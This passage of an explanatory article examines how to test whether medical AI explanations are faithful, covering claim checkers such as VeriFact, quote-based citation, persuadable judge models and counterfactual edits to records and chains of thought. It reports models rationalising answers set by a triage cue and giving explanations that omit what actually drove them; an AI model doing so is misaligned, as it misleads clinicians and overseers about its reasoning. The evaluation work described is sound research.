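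Kumaran and colleagues then changed the model's confidence directly. They took the difference in Gemma 3 27B's internal activity between high-confidence and low-confidence trials, and added it to or subtracted it from the model's activity while it answered. The model declined 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence, while its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

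The questions were the same throughout, so the model answered far more of them without having learned anything. If a triage sentence had a similar internal effect, the model might both state an inflated percentage and stop asking for the missing D-dimer. The comparison is tentative because the researchers intervened inside the model, not through the prompt. They also chose their trials by the gap between confidence in the best answer and confidence in declining, so the added activity may partly encode a willingness to answer.

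## Checking each stated detail against the record

Someone with the patient's chart can check each claim in a model's explanation separately, for example by looking up whether a cited D-dimer result exists. A doctor can't tell this from a stated confidence of 80%. The check shows whether the record supports the details, but not whether the model based its answer on them.

### From an explanation to a list of claims

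The checker, a person or a program, first splits the explanation into single claims that can each be true or false, then sorts them by what would support them. A patient fact, such as a heart rate, needs a passage in the record. A piece of medical knowledge, such as the effect of long flights on clotting, needs a guideline, textbook or study. An inference, such as the diagnosis, needs premises that have passed the check and reasoning from them that a clinician would accept. For each claim, the checker then looks for the passage that is supposed to support it and decides whether that passage states, entails, contradicts or doesn't mention the claim.

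Suppose the explanation in the chest-pain case reads: "Pulmonary embolism is the most likely diagnosis. The patient is tachycardic and recently took a long flight, which increases the risk of clots, and the raised D-dimer supports this." (Tachycardic means having a fast heart rate.)

| Claim | Kind | Supporting passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient recently took a long flight | Patient fact | The flight in the record | Passes, because the record states it |
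| The patient is tachycardic | Patient fact | Heart rate of 104 | Passes, because a rate above 100 entails it |
| The patient's D-dimer is raised | Patient fact | None | Fails, because the record has no D-dimer result |
| Long flights increase the risk of clots | Medical knowledge | None cited | Open until someone finds a source |
| A raised D-dimer supports embolism | Medical knowledge | None cited | Open, and infection can raise it too |
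| Embolism is the most likely diagnosis | Inference | The flight, the heart rate and the pain | Doubtful without the D-dimer, since pneumonia is also possible |

A program that splits the text by extracting only assertions would miss the invented D-dimer result, because the sentence presupposes that the level was raised and asserts only that this supports the diagnosis.

A causal link, stated with a word such as "because", is also a claim to check. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital summary that attributed a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock. The patient had both septic shock and a breathing tube, but according to the notes, the doctors had put the tube in for a procedure. A checker who looked up the shock and the tube separately would have passed both. Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also introduce errors. From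 a sentence listing several tests and several normal findings, the researchers' software produced the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes.

A program that only matches wording could mark the diagnosis as supported because the words "pulmonary embolism" appear in the prompt's triage sentence. But that sentence supports the claim that the triage team suspects an embolism, not that the patient has one.

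### Checking text against patient records

Chung and colleagues' program, VeriFact, automates this procedure for patient facts. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, splits both the text under review and the patient's notes into short statements. For each statement in the text, the program retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant ones from the notes. The same model then labels the statement from the text "supported", "not supported" (meaning the notes contradict it or support only part of it) or "not addressed".

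The researchers tested VeriFact on two hospital-stay summaries for each of 100 patients, one written by a doctor and one by the Llama model. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each of 13,290 statements, which took 1,618 hours in total. The majority label became the reference, with further review where all three differed. On the model-written summaries, VeriFact's best configurations matched the reference for 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of the sentences and 88.5% of the claims.

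Chung and colleagues take this to suggest that VeriFact is better at the task than the average clinician, but the comparison favours the program. VeriFact's score measures its agreement with a majority vote, which removes many individual mistakes, while the clinicians' score measures agreement between individuals, who each make mistakes. With two possible labels, if two clinicians were each right 94% of the time and made independent mistakes, they would agree on only 89% of claims. The clinicians may therefore have been more accurate than VeriFact on single claims.

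Most statements in the model-written summaries were supported, so a program that answered "supported" every time would have scored well. An invented D-dimer result would be among the few unsupported statements, which the clinicians themselves found hard to judge. Among single claims that at least one clinician had marked "not supported", agreement was 34%. When three people split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so 34% suggests that the clinicians were seldom unanimous that a claim was unsupported. A published agreement rate is therefore of little use for judging a checker without the share of unsupported claims that the checker caught.

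VeriFact was poor at separating "not supported" from "not addressed" and tended to choose "not supported". The difference matters because if an explanation gives the heart rate as 84, the doctor should correct it to the recorded 104, but if it gives a D-dimer level that isn't in the record, the doctor should find out whether the laboratory has a result. Merging the two labels raised agreement on the doctor-written summaries to about 79%. This was still well below the figures for model-written text, because the doctors had drawn on conversations and notes that VeriFact didn't have.

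A verdict of "not addressed" also requires checking the whole record, and VeriFact's judge is given at most 50 statements from it. Agreement was still rising at 50 statements, so the program was probably rejecting some supported claims because it hadn't retrieved the right passage. The chest-pain record is short enough to avoid this problem, but the record of a month in intensive care would be too long.

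VeriFact treats all the notes as true, so its verdicts would depend on their accuracy even if its search were perfect. If somebody had pasted last year's raised D-dimer into today's note, a claim that the D-dimer is raised now could pass. VeriFact also can't detect omissions, so an explanation that left out every finding against embolism could get full marks.

### Checking cited references

Checking claims about medical knowledge requires sources outside the chart. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built SourceCheckup, a program that writes medical questions, splits each model's answers into statements and has GPT-4 compare every statement with the sources cited for it. They ran five models on 1,200 questions, which produced more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with the consensus of three US-licensed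 doctors 88% of the time. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, notes that the doctors agreed with each other less often, but this again compares agreement with a consensus to agreement between individuals.

An 88% agreement rate is less reassuring for a whole explanation than for one claim. If a checker were right 88% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all six verdicts in the chest-pain table right only 46% of the time.

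Models without web access gave valid web addresses for only 40% to 70% of their references, according to *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* A version of GPT-4 with web search didn't invent addresses, but nearly half of its answers contained at least one statement that its references didn't support. The published version of the study, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025), found that about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support.

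A source can also support a claim and still be the wrong one to rely on. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the person and decision at hand. A leaflet on flying during pregnancy might state that long flights increase the risk of clots, but it would be a weak basis for assessing a 58-year-old with chest pain.

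### Real quotes that don't cover the claim

A doctor given a link to a long guideline has to search it for the relevant sentence. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can provide that sentence. They gave 14 models from six companies 222 questions about four American guidelines on cardiovascular prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions for each of 74 guideline subsections: a factual lookup, a short patient case, and a question about how to discuss the matter with a patient. For each question, every model received the same retrieved sections and was told to answer in two or three sentences, with a short word-for-word quote after each claim.

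The researchers scored the answers in stages. Citation coverage is the share of claims that have a citation. Verbatim compliance is the share of citations whose quote appears in the cited section, allowing for minor formatting differences and an ellipsis in the middle. Among claims with at least one real quote, strict support is the share whose quotes back up every point, while a lenient version also counts claims backed up only in part. The certified claim rate is the share of all claims that are fully supported by a real quote. Ordinary software can check whether a quote is real, but assessing support requires judgement, so the researchers used another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, for that step.

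The table gives results for eight of the models. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the instructions asked for a quote that supported every point of the claim instead of a short quote.

| Model | Claims with a real quote | Certified claims | Certified claims when the quote had to cover every point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 88.2% |
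| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 8.3% |

Eleven of the 14 models attached a real quote to more than 90% of their claims, but their certified rates ranged from 33% to 78%. Finding a quote in the source is therefore weak evidence that the quote supports the claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. Its quote covered the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting time of 12 weeks.

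Additions like this made up 347 of Claude Opus 5's 401 shortfalls. In another 40, the claim was stronger than the quote, as when "should" becomes "must". None of its quotes contradicted the claim. When DeepSeek V4 Flash searched the sections that Claude had received, it found real quotes that supplied the missing support for 316 claims, which raised the share with full support to 85.1%. Most of these claims therefore had a basis in the guidelines, but Claude quoted too little of it.

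The request for short quotes probably contributed. With the changed instructions, strict support rose for all 14 models, by 11.3 percentage points on average, and the quotes were about 27% longer. The gain in certified claims was smaller, averaging about nine points across all 14 models. That figure is probably a little too high, because Zhang and colleagues compared the new instructions with the first of three runs under the old ones, and most models scored below their own average in that run. Compared with the average of the three runs, the gain is about seven points. GPT-4.1-mini got worse on this measure because fewer of its claims had a real quote.

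Long sentences also explain part of the gap, since they contain more to support. About half of the Claude Opus 5 claims that had real quotes were 35 words or longer, compared with 29% for GPT-5.4. But among these long claims, 28% of Claude's and 72% of GPT-5.4's were strictly supported, so length can't explain the whole gap.

Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims by hand without seeing the judge model's verdicts. One agreed with the judge on 91% of the claims and the other on 89%, though another judge model was noticeably stricter. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were also favourable, because every question had an answer in the guidelines.

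For the chest-pain record, requiring an exact quote for every patient fact would make "a raised D-dimer" fairly easy to catch. If the model made up a quote, software wouldn't find it in the record. If the model instead cited "heart rate 104", the quote would be real but wouldn't support the claim, so catching the error would take the second, less reliable check.

### When a literal check rejects sound medicine

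Strict support makes sense as a standard for a dose or a test result. But much of what doctors write is interpretation, which a literal checker can wrongly flag as invented. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in SOAP notes, the structured notes that clinicians write after a visit to record the patient's account (subjective), the findings (objective), the assessment and the plan.

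The researchers had a language model write notes from 100 consultation transcripts. A judge model told to flag anything not directly stated in the transcript classed 35.2% of the claims as hallucinations. A second judge had access to standard medical terminology and accepted paraphrases and reasonable clinical inferences. It flagged 9.1%, while human annotators flagged 10.4%.

In their example, a man who has taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months has burning pain in his upper abdomen after meals. The doctor orders a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers but never names a diagnosis, so the literal judge rejected "peptic ulcer disease". It also rejected "emesis", the medical word for vomiting, and "lisinopril", because the patient had called the drug by its brand name, Zestril. A model trained to satisfy this judge would write notes that leave out much of what a doctor wants from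 them.

The literal judge was clearly too strict, but the evidence for the lenient one is thin. Similar averages of 9.1% and 10.4% don't show that the judge and the annotators flagged the same claims. In the worked example, the lenient judge accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, although the transcript contains no vital signs. The same note records 15 pack-years of smoking, which implies a pack a day, but the patient had said only that he smoked for about fifteen years. The researchers list two fabrications that both judges caught, a family history of bowel cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, but neither appears in the sample note. These show that the lenient judge rejects blatant inventions, which are easier to spot than a stock phrase with no basis.

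Labeling the inferences in a note removes part of the disagreement. If the note reads "Probable peptic ulcer disease, inferred from daily ibuprofen and pain after meals", the checker can look up two patient facts literally and assess one clinical step. Without the label, the checker has to decide whether the diagnosis is the doctor's or a new one.

The same approach separates three sentences about the chest-pain patient that a careless reader might treat alike. "Possible pulmonary embolism, inferred from the flight, the heart rate and the pain" is a reasonable inference that states its premises. "An embolism would usually raise the D-dimer" is medical knowledge and needs a source. "The D-dimer is raised" reports a result, and adding "inferred" wouldn't help, because nobody can infer a laboratory result when the record doesn't show that the test was done. Even the lenient judge is instructed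 to reject a test that the transcript doesn't mention. Extending that rule to all measurements and bedside observations would also catch "in no acute distress", though it would annoy some clinicians who write the phrase by habit.

Labels don't determine how strong an inference has to be. Two competent doctors, or two checkers, could disagree about whether a flight and a heart rate of 104 make embolism "probable" or only "possible". Checkers also have to verify that the model applied the labels correctly.

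### Citations added afterwards

*Verifiable by Construction* told the models to write each claim first and then append its quote. This order can lead to what Wallat and colleagues called post-rationalisation, because the quote came too late to influence the claim's wording, although the section it came from may have influenced it. In the search for missing evidence, a different model attached 316 quotes to finished claims. Those quotes can help a doctor verify the claims, but they can't show why Claude made them.

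If the triage sentence had determined the diagnosis in the chest-pain case, quoting the exact line about the flight and citing a guideline on travel and clots would make the explanation easier to check but no more faithful.

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* cites a randomised study in which clinicians trusted AI recommendations substantially more when the recommendations were broken into separate claims with links to guidelines. If the claims are checked accurately, more trust in each one is reasonable. But listing verified findings beside a diagnosis also suggests that the model based the diagnosis on them, which these checks can't establish.

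### Checkers that a good argument can sway

A language model that checks an explanation may accept it because it was written to be convincing. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Med-StepBench*, using cancer scans that combine PET, which shows how active tissues are, with CT, which shows anatomy. They paired the scans with more than a million statements about organs, lesions, measurements and diagnoses. Some were true, and others were made false by changing a detail in a plausible way. The model has to decide whether each statement fits the scan.

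In one experiment, the researchers added to the statement a rationale written by either a language model or a clinician. The table shows the share of false statements each checker caught.

| Checker | No rationale | Model-written rationale | Clinician-written rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 98% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 96% | 70% |
| MedM-VL 3D | 90% | 86% | 72% |
| Med-Flamingo | 84% | 24% | 76% |
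| MedM-VL 2D | 60% | 57% | 58% |

Clinician-written rationales made four of the five models miss noticeably more false statements. Model-written rationales had no consistent effect, although the performance of Med-Flamingo, a small medical model, collapsed. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the clinicians' rationales were more persuasive because they resembled the reports in the models' training data.

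However, the high figures in the "no rationale" column are misleading. Only about half of the statements that the two Gemini models flagged were actually false. If half of the statements in the test were false, as in two of the benchmark's four stages, a model that flagged statements at random would be right about as often. On that assumption, Gemini 2.5 Flash also flagged about 96% of the true statements without a rationale and about 83% with a clinician's rationale. The rationale seems to have made the model more willing to accept both true and false statements. The model could barely tell them apart even without a rationale, so the rationale could not have made it much worse at doing so.

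That still counts as priming and should worry anyone who uses a model as a checker, but the effect may be weaker with written records. Comparing a claim with a sentence in a chart is easier than reading a scan, and judgments from VeriFact and SourceCheckup matched those of clinicians far more often than expected by chance.

Another simple precaution is to keep the rest of the explanation out of the judge's input, as two of the systems above already do. VeriFact's judge receives one statement and the facts retrieved from the notes, and the judge in *Verifiable by Construction* receives the question, one claim and its quotes. In the chest-pain example, the judge would receive "the patient's D-dimer is raised" and the four findings in the record, but not the sentences that make a raised D-dimer sound like the obvious next finding. The judge's input should also leave out the triage sentence,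 which could prime the judge just as it primed the model that wrote the explanation.

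## Testing whether the cited evidence changed the answer

The hint experiments changed only the cue. A fuller test also changes the patient's record, while keeping the cue the same, to find out whether a finding such as the flight affected the diagnosis.

### Changing the cue and the record separately

A researcher could write two versions of the invented chest-pain record. The first is the original, with the flight. In the second, the patient hasn't travelled but has a temperature of 39.2°C and a cough with green sputum, which make pneumonia more likely. The researcher combines each version with each of two triage sentences, one for suspected embolism and one for suspected pneumonia, and runs each of the four prompts 100 times. The table shows three invented patterns of results, measured by the share of runs in which the model diagnoses embolism.

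| Record | Triage team suspects | Mostly the record | Mostly the cue | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Embolism | 75% | 95% | 90% |
| Flight | Pneumonia | 60% | 10% | 45% |
| Fever and cough | Embolism | 15% | 90% | 50% |
| Fever and cough | Pneumonia | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the first pattern, switching the triage sentence moves the share by 12.5 percentage points on average, and switching the record moves it by 57.5, as expected from grounded reasoning. The small effect of the triage sentence is reasonable because the team's suspicion is itself some evidence.

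In the second pattern, the triage sentence moves the share by 85 points, while the record moves it by only 5. The model is rationalising an answer that the cue determined if, for the same patient, it cites the flight when the team suspects embolism and the oxygen saturation when the team suspects pneumonia. If it writes that it is following the triage team, it is neglecting the record but reporting its reason faithfully. In the third pattern, the effects are 45 and 40 points, so an explanation that cites only the flight is incomplete.

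With 100 runs per prompt, each share has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to tell these patterns apart. A single run of each prompt would not be enough to distinguish them.

The change to the record has to be one that ought to change the diagnosis. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes MamaBench, a benchmark of 217 pairs of short narratives about mothers and children. Within each pair, a single clinical detail changes the correct diagnosis. A typical failure was to keep the diagnosis that fitted the unedited version. MamaBench doesn't also vary a cue, so it covers only the part of the design that changes the record.

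### Removing the findings a model cites

Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the cited evidence changed the answer, using the same three models and 100 exam questions as in their hint experiment. Each model answered in at most five reasoning steps, each of which had to include a reason and an exact quote from the question. Software then replaced one quote at a time with the word "REDACTED" and gave the model the edited question to answer from scratch.

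They report three main measures. Causal density is the share of a question's steps whose removal changes the answer, averaged over all questions. The damage rate is the average share of removals that make the answer wrong, for questions the model first answered correctly. The rescue rate is the average share of removals that make the answer right, for questions the model first answered wrongly.

Suppose a model correctly diagnoses embolism in the chest-pain case and quotes five details: the age, the pain, the heart rate, the oxygen saturation and the flight. Removing the flight changes the answer to pneumonia, and removing any of the other four changes nothing. One of the five removals changes the answer, so the causal density is 20%. That change makes a correct answer wrong, so the damage rate is also 20%. In a second case, the model starts with a wrong answer. Two of the five removals change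 it, one to the right diagnosis and one to another wrong one, so the causal density is 40% and the rescue rate is 20%. Over both cases, three of the ten removals change the answer, so the causal density is 30%.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal density | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Damage rate | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Rescue rate | 31% | 14% | 22% |
| Questions first answered wrongly | 8 | 14 | 11 |
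| Accuracy before removal | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Average accuracy after removal | 90% | 78% | 84% |

About one redaction in ten changed the answer, whereas a wrong hint changed 72% to 82% of answers in the hint experiment. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a hint pushes the model towards one option and a redaction only removes information, but the difference is large.

Afolabi and colleagues point out that rescue rates exceeded damage rates. They conclude that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them, which suggests that the cited reasons often weren't the real ones. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the two rates apply to groups of very different sizes. GPT-5 got 92 questions right, and 5% of 92 is about 4.6. It got eight wrong, and 31% of eight is about 2.5. A removal was therefore nearly twice as likely to spoil a right answer as to repair a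 wrong one, and the ratio is higher still for the other two models. That is also why accuracy fell for all three. (The paper's main text puts Claude's fall at one point and its appendix at eight, but only the appendix figure fits the damage and rescue rates.)

GPT-5's rescue rate comes from only eight questions and at most 40 removals. A high rate is also roughly what one would expect without any rationalisation, because a model's answers are probably least stable on the questions it gets wrong. Any small change to the wording may then change the answer, sometimes to the correct one.

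The design removes evidence from the question, not reasoning steps as the paper says, and the model then reasons again from what remains. The result is therefore evidence about whether the answer depended on the quoted finding, not whether it depended on the sentence the model wrote about that finding. The experiment also can't test invented findings, because every quote has to match the question exactly. For example, the model couldn't cite "a raised D-dimer" for the chest-pain patient, because the question doesn't mention one.

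### Answers that change anyway

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used a similar score on 150 questions from the same exam collection and six models, five of them with openly available weights. Each model answered and named five clinical concepts that had mattered. The researchers removed the mention of one concept at a time and asked again. The score is

number of removals that change the answer / number of concepts cited.

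The share averaged 23.3%, or fewer than 1.2 of the five concepts. It was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%), which Bolla and colleagues call a correctness paradox. They suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then add plausible clinical reasons. The share was also lower for questions on which a model gave the same answer every time.

A simpler explanation is that some answers change whenever the model runs again. In a separate experiment that ran each question ten times with some randomness in picking tokens, GPT-4o-mini gave its most common answer 92% of the time. If that rate were the same for every question, two runs of an unedited question would disagree about 15% of the time. Removing a concept changed the model's answer 25% of the time. If the removal runs used similar settings, more than half of those changes might have happened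 without any removal. Wrong answers are probably less stable than right ones, so random variation alone would give them a higher score. It would also produce the link between inconsistency and a high score.

In the paper's worked example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini cites five concepts. Bolla and colleagues count three of them as causal, including "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism". Neither term appears in the case as they quote it. Unless the full question or its options contained these terms, removing them would have left the prompt as it was, and the changed answers would have come from chance.

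To account for random variation, the researcher runs the unedited question as often as the edited one, then subtracts the rate at which the unedited question's answer changes from the rate for the edited question. If the chest-pain diagnosis changes in 8% of reruns with the unedited question and 20% of reruns without the flight, only the 12-point difference is evidence that the flight affected the diagnosis.

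### When two findings each suffice

Redundancy makes cited evidence look less important than it is, and is harder to correct for than chance, which makes it look more important. Suppose the chest-pain record also notes a swollen calf, which can be a sign of a clot in the leg. The figures below, again invented, are the model's probability of embolism for each version of the record.

| Record contains | Probability of embolism | Diagnosis |
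|---|---|---|
| Flight and swollen calf | 92% | Embolism |
| Swollen calf only | 80% | Embolism |
| Flight only | 70% | Embolism |
| Neither | 25% | Pneumonia |

Removing either the flight or the calf finding leaves the diagnosis unchanged. An experimenter who removed one finding at a time would record a causal density of zero and might conclude that the model had made up its reasons afterwards. But the diagnosis does depend on the two findings together, because removing both would change it. A doctor would reason in much the same way.

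Exam questions contain many such overlaps because their writers usually supply several clues to one diagnosis. In the example that Afolabi and colleagues print, a baby boy has repeated infections, silver hair and unusual-looking white blood cells. The software redacts "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentions hospital stays "due to his bacterial infections", so the model still has the fact that the test was meant to remove. Jiang and colleagues note more generally that redacting one step can't distinguish an unnecessary finding from one that the remaining text repeats. Afolabi and colleagues accept this and describe their figures as a lower bound on causal influence.

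Redundant clues may also explain the correctness paradox. When a question contains many clues to the right answer, a model is more likely to get it right, and removing any one clue is less likely to change the answer. Bolla and colleagues also found lower scores on questions that most models answered correctly. They list redundant clues as a limitation of their method.

Group removal addresses this problem by removing several findings together. Removing both the flight and the calf changes the diagnosis, which shows that at least one of them matters. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, from 32 for five findings to 1,024 for ten. Removing all the findings that the model cited at once requires fewer tests. But removing half of a short record will disturb almost any diagnosis, so the experimenter should also remove the same number of uncited findings in a separate test. If the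 answer changes much more often when the cited findings are removed, they influenced it more than the others did.

Probability shifts show effects too small to change the diagnosis. Removing the flight lowers the probability of embolism by 12 points, from 92% to 80%, and removing the calf finding lowers it by 22, to 70%. Each effect depends on what else is in the record. Once the calf finding has been removed, removing the flight lowers the probability by 45 points, from 70% to 25%. Averaging each item's effect over both orders of removal gives its Shapley value, which is 28.5 points for the flight and 38.5 for the calf finding. The two add up to the full drop of 67 points, from 92% to 25%.

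Measuring shifts in probability can still miss redundant evidence when a model is nearly certain. If the probability of its answer were 99% with both findings and 98% with either one alone, removing one finding would lower it by one percentage point, which few experiments could detect. Removing both findings together would still show whether the answer depended on them.

### Comparing each effect with what the model cites

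To judge whether an explanation is faithful, we have to compare it with a measure of what influenced the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) does this for every relevant detail, or "concept", in a question.

In one hiring example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. Its explanations mentioned the candidates' traits or skills in 85% of cases, their ages in 62% and their gender in none. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model still preferred the woman, now the other candidate, 70% of the time, so gender had a large effect that the explanations left out.

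To put a number on such effects, Matton and colleagues compare the model's distribution of answers before and after a change. If *p* is the probability of an answer for the original question and *p*′ its probability for the edited one, the effect of the edit is

Σ *p*′ × ln(*p*′ / *p*),

summed over the possible answers. This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the edit changes nothing and grows as the two distributions move apart. If a concept has several possible alternative values, the researchers average over them. They then calculate how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two lists, so it is high when the model mostly cites the concepts that affect its answers.

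In an invented set of results for the original chest-pain record, the model diagnoses embolism in 80% of runs and pneumonia in the rest.

| Change to the prompt | Embolism after the change | Effect | Explanations citing the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the flight | 50% | 0.22 | 95% |
| Change the heart rate to 72 | 75% | 0.01 | 90% |
| Change the oxygen saturation to 98% | 78% | 0.001 | 40% |
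| Remove the triage sentence | 30% | 0.58 | 5% |

The correlation across the four rows is −0.63, so the explanations are misleading. Across the first three rows alone it is +0.59, which looks fairly good. Testing only the findings in the record would make this model seem much more faithful than it is, so the list of concepts has to include the cue.

A correlation is unreliable with so few concepts per question. Matton and colleagues therefore pool information across a set of questions, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size. They use a second language model to identify the concepts, write the edited questions and judge which concepts each explanation cites. On medical questions, they report cases in which explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer. All three models are now old, so the method will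 probably stay useful for longer than those findings.

The method also changes only one concept at a time, so it can underestimate the influence of findings that support each other. It can detect a fall in an answer's probability from 92% to 80%, which a score that only counts changed answers would miss.

### Edits that make the record look odd

Some of the changes in the last table replace a finding and others delete it. Changing the heart rate to 72 shows what the model would conclude if the patient's pulse were normal, while deleting the heart rate shows what it would conclude if nobody had measured it. Redaction differs from deletion because a phrase like "the patient recently REDACTED" reveals that the record once contained something there. A model might reasonably treat the gap as a sign that the missing words were important, or guess them from the rest of the sentence.

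Afolabi and colleagues discuss this risk but think that the marker alone is unlikely to explain their rescue rates. They rely on Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, who preferred a visible marker because deleting words can leave ungrammatical text unlike anything in a model's training data. Madsen and colleagues found that telling Llama 2 70B that the text might contain redacted words hardly affected its accuracy on four general language tasks. This suggests that the instruction is harmless, but does not show that redacting a finding from a medical case has no side effects. Madsen and colleagues also let the model answer "unknown", whereas Afolabi and colleagues required one of five letters. When an essential finding was redacted, the model could not answer "unknown" and may have chosen the most familiar diagnosis instead.

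A control can separate the effect of the redaction marker from the effect of removing the finding. The experimenter redacts something irrelevant of about the same length, such as the name of the airline, and checks how often the diagnosis changes. As another control, Afolabi and colleagues suggest repeating the removals with a neutral placeholder.

Madsen and colleagues also tested having the model write the natural edit itself. They asked it for the smallest change that would reverse its answer, then gave it the edited text in a new session. In their example, Llama 2 rejected a job applicant. Asked for an edit that would reverse this, it changed the degree on the CV from biology to computer science, and in the new session it accepted the applicant. The new session matters because, in the old one, the model could give the reversed answer just to match the request. For the chest-pain patient,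 the model would be asked for the smallest edit that changes its diagnosis to pneumonia. If it deletes the mention of the flight and still diagnoses embolism in a new session, its account of what mattered was wrong.

Passing this check shows that the edit is enough to change the answer, but not that the edited detail was the only reason for the original answer. Results also varied by task and model. For example, Llama 2 70B could produce edits that worked for film reviews but not for the other three tasks.

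### Editing the question and the chain of thought

The experiments described so far change what the model reads about the patient. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did this too, and separately edited the reasoning the model had already written. It tested 14 models with 30 kinds of edit on four sets of medical questions, producing about 364,000 responses.

The main edits to the question changed the patient's age to a different stage of life, swapped the sex, negated a finding ("reports" became "does not report") or reversed a word such as "acute". The researchers then checked whether the new chain of thought mentioned the edit and whether the answer changed. The table combines 10,615 such edits across 11 open models.

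| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Chain mentions the edit** | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| **Chain doesn't mention the edit** | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues' main measure is the chain-decoupling rate, which is the 72.9% figure. In their example, a question about preventing acute mountain sickness becomes one about chronic mountain sickness, but Llama 3.1 8B still writes about the acute form and still chooses acetazolamide.

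The software that searched for mentions of the edit found nearly all the chains that a human reader judged to contain one, but about half of the mentions it counted were false alarms. Using a language model as the judge instead gave almost the same overall rate, 74.3%, though that model was one of those being audited.

However, an unchanged answer was often right. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions. One judged that about three required a different answer, and the other judged that none did. Xu and colleagues report that the original answer remained defensible for 98.5% of the questions. That figure includes questions that at least one clinician called ambiguous, and both clinicians saw clearly no shift in only 60.4%. In about a quarter of the sample, the edit was an added irrelevant sentence, which shouldn't have changed the answer. Even so, the review means that most of the 72.9%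 can't be treated as wrong answers.

The failure to mention the edit is the more serious criticism, but it can also have an innocent explanation. Judging by how often each kind of edit could be applied, probably more than half of the edits changed the patient's age or sex. If the chest-pain patient were 80 instead of 58, a model could consider the new age, decide that embolism was still the best answer and discuss only the flight and the heart rate. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can't detect this. This explanation doesn't excuse the mountain sickness example, where the chain describes the wrong condition.

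The right-hand column may be better evidence of unfaithful explanations. When the answer did change, the chain failed to mention the edit about 85% of the time (16.6 out of 19.5). But irrelevant text also easily disturbed these models, so some of those answers may have changed because of the new wording rather than the new meaning. The edits sometimes produced strange questions too. Negating "presents with" can describe a patient who has come to the doctor but does not have the main complaint, and one of the two clinicians judged 27% of the edited questions medically invalid.

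In the second set of edits, Xu and colleagues left the question intact and altered the chain of thought. They cut it short, deleted a step, changed a number, swapped two steps or inserted an irrelevant note, then had the model continue to an answer. The median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero, and 11 of them changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. In a third test, asking nine open models to reason step by step gave no better accuracy than asking for the answer directly.

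The researchers infer from this that the chain mostly doesn't determine the answer. Steady accuracy only weakly supports this inference, because changes from right to wrong can offset changes from wrong to right. Their appendix also reports how often individual answers changed. The table compares two of the edits with irrelevant additions as a control.

| Model | Chain cut short | Irrelevant note added to chain | Sentence deleted from question | Irrelevant sentence added to question |
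|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 15% | 48% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 3% | 35% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 16% | 41% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 3% | 33% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 17% | 1% | 34% | 19% |
| Med42 8B | 23% | 5% | 42% | 26% |
| Meditron 7B | 53% | 40% | 72% | 72% |

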